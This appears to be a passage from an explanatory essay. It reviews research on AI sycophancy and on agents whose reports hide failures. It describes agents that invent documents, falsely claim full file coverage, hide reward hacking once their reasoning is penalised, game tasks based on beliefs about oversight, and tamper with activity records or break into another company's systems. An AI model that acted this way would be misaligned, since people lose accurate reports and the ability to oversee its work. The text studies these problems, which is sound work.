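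Assistants that remember their users may be more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, and the researchers wrote the questions to provoke agreement, so the rise could be smaller in ordinary use.

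### How far the comparison with people goes

Like people, a model can learn to agree without intending to. Step 4 of the training reweights answers so that rewarded ones become more frequent. If the model already gives some agreeable answers and the judge favours them even slightly, they become more common.

People who rate language models also resemble people who judge other people. They mostly prefer the truth but give some credit for agreement, and like the judges in the Lyon experiment, they gain nothing by doing so.

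The comparison fails on what the learner stands to gain, because a model has no career and its reward is a number that developers use to adjust it. Most users who later talk to the model have no power over it, yet it still agrees with them. The Lyon contestants conformed much less when chance chose the winner, while a trained model keeps agreeing in every conversation. Jones's idea of dependence therefore can't predict which users will get the most agreement.

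A model also has no equivalent of the moral cost that Tulips subtracted from the flatterer's expected gain. RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version, but the penalty discourages changes toward honesty as much as changes toward flattery. Only the raters' preference for truth works against agreement, and they can't always tell what is true.

RLHF also learns from far more comparisons than any employee sees. Suppose a manager prefers agreement 62% of the time. An analyst who has seen ten of his reactions could estimate that figure with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so she could easily conclude that he has no preference. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, and a reward model can pick up a bias that the raters have never noticed.

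Finally, RLHF directly alters the network that produces all of a model's answers, and every copy carries the change, whereas the analyst can praise the forecast and privately keep her own estimate. The correct answers left in the models' reasoning suggest that the training may change what a model tells people more than what it can work out. Developers can undo the change by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did in about a day, while an employer can only try to teach people new habits or hire different people.

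## Do AI agents hide bad news from the people they work for?

A chatbot only writes, so its users can read everything it does. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can also open files, search the web, run programs and carry out a job over dozens of steps. The person who set the job usually reads only the report at the end, much as the analyst's manager sees her forecast but not which customer records she opened.

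Researchers who compared AI agents' reports with records of the agents' actions have found many reports that leave out a failure or describe work the agent never did.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took their question from research on employees who mislead their superiors. They define upward deception as an agent's report that makes a task look successful when the record shows it failed. This definition requires no motive, so "deceive" and "conceal" here mean that the report doesn't match the record, not necessarily that the agent tried to mislead anyone.

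The researchers gave 200 tasks to each of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some tasks asked a question about a file, and others asked the agent to find a document online, save it and then use it. The researchers arranged for something to go wrong in every task and removed any wording that put explicit pressure on the agent. GPT-5 then judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

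| What went wrong | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file wouldn't open, but one with a similar name would | Using the other file without mentioning this | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
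| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download didn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name, in 22% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45% when the document didn't exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often invented files but consistently labelled them as synthetic.

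One agent looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto logged "Dose found: None" but then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Other agents invented medical records or policy reports and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. For the analyst, the equivalent would be to enter the two lost customers as renewed and build next year's budget on them.

Every task included a problem that an honest agent would have to report, so these rates apply only to jobs that go wrong. One of the tested models also served as the judge.

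### Which instructions helped

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models that concealed the most. The table shows how often each model concealed a problem before and after the change.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
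| An instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

The effect of the answer format suggests that agents concealed some problems because they were following instructions. An agent that has to choose one of several options has no obvious place to write that the file wouldn't open. Companies that ask project managers to report a project's status as a single colour may have the same problem.

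Asking outright for honesty greatly reduced concealment, but the models still concealed between a quarter and a half of the problems. Removing the second task made agents more likely to admit that a download had failed, but no less likely to invent the file. Removing hints about what the document contained had little effect.

### Claiming to have read everything

These agents faced impossible jobs, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 newer models on jobs they could have finished. Their instructions were to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review.

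Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

The models differed in how they misled. These are the results for five of them, out of 100 runs each:

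| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok 4.6 mostly omitted the gap, which is upward filtering in the strict sense. The Claude models rarely omitted it, but often made a false report instead.

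An agent's claim to have covered every file is weak evidence that it did. Across all 12 models, agents completed 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have completed another 409. Even if they had also reported every complete review as complete, only 47% of their claims would have been true.

The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew to look again. A developer who rewarded only the number of defects found would give these agents the lowest marks, even though they had reported their incomplete work honestly.

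Some agents can hand part of a job to subagents, which do the work and report back. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Using them increased the number of complete reviews, but the six models still failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete. A lead agent that repeats a subagent's claim without checking it is like a middle manager who passes on what he was told.

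The researchers chose large, tangled sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore come from only five kinds of review, all of them demanding.

### Complaints from ordinary users

Misleading reports also turn up in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that agents had misdescribed their own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3%. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after it reported changing it. Because the study covers only reported failures, it doesn't show how often agents mislead people overall.

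Many false reports contain a good deal of truth. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The person who asked for the work still didn't have it. Overstated success of this kind made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

The newest models may be better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But an agent that doesn't cheat can still overstate how much it has done. The evidence on agents' reports also needs better checking. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about AI agents that do research, this evidence comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI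 judge, and nobody has compared their verdicts claim by claim with those of people who didn't know what the judge had decided.

### Training that reached the model's reasoning

Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of trouble. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that describes a training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself. Google looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

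During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

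Pressure on the model's reasoning had much the same effect as punishing the messenger. A manager who marks people down for mentioning problems will hear about fewer of them, even though just as many exist. Error counts in Edmondson's hospital units were hard to interpret for the same reason. The comparison isn't exact, since the messengers in John and colleagues' experiments weren't responsible for the bad news, while this model had taken the shortcuts itself. Its reasoning was also more like the analyst's private notes, which her manager happens to read, than a report to a superior.

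In a comparable run where the thoughts were not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. However, this was a small run, separate from any production model, and Google had to infer hacking from features of the solutions.

### Training, imitation or error?

An agent might hide a failure because training rewarded reports of success, because it imitates people who write such reports, or because it has lost track of what it did.

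Some agents that seem to hide bad news have probably just made a mistake. The agent that uploaded code to the wrong place may have had no sign in its record that anything was wrong. A misunderstanding can also look like dishonesty. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its ability at chess. It used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. In the first 20 games, the model may have thought the program was allowed and so seen nothing to disclose, although the definition may also have worked as a warning.

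Error can't explain every case. The agent that logged "Dose found: None" had the correct information. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which the model's reasoning identified a rule, considered a way to comply, broke the rule anyway and discussed hiding this from the user. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's tendency to game tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points. A model that was merely confused shouldn't respond to any of these factors. But that experiment studied how the model did its tasks, not how it reported on them.

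Smyth and colleagues can't separate error from the other explanations, because they compared reports with records and did not judge intent. Honest confusion should sometimes lead an agent to claim it did less work than it did, as some software project managers made their projects look worse than they were. But the researchers put every complete review in one category, whatever the agent claimed, so their results don't show how often agents understated their work.

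They suspect that training is the cause. On an easy task, doing the work and reporting it done go together, so rewarding either encourages both. On a long, tedious task, doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. A grader who sees only the report may prefer the agent that claims to have finished, whether or not it has. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

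That remedy seems to have worked only in part. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always reported that a nonexistent document was missing, a result they attribute to OpenAI's training. But when it lacked a download tool, it failed to report this 72.5% of the time. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The fix didn't spread to similar situations, but these results don't prove that training caused the concealment.

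Google's comparison is more direct evidence about training, because mentions of hacking fell only in the run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. But it concerns shortcuts the model left out of its reasoning, not false reports to users.

Imitation is the least tested explanation. People probably write "done" more often than they describe what they skipped, and a model that learns from their text could pick up the habit. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, as Yao and colleagues did for sycophancy, but neither Guo and colleagues nor Smyth and colleagues made that comparison. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help show how much of the concealment comes from training.

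### Checking the record

A developer can check every file an agent opened and every command it ran. An employer rarely has such a detailed record of an analyst's work, and the analyst would probably resent being monitored that closely. A developer can also run the same job 20 times, or change one sentence of the instructions and run it again, without the agent remembering earlier attempts.

Checking the record can make admitting that a job is unfinished score higher than falsely claiming it is done. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished job, 0.2 for admitting that a job is unfinished, and 0 for a false claim of completion that it catches. If it reads only the report and catches 30% of false claims, a false claim averages 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for an admission. If it checks the record and catches 95%, a false claim averages 0.05 points, a quarter of the score for an admission.

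A developer who relies on an agent's record has to collect it somewhere the agent can't change it. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the grader to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear evidence of faked actions.
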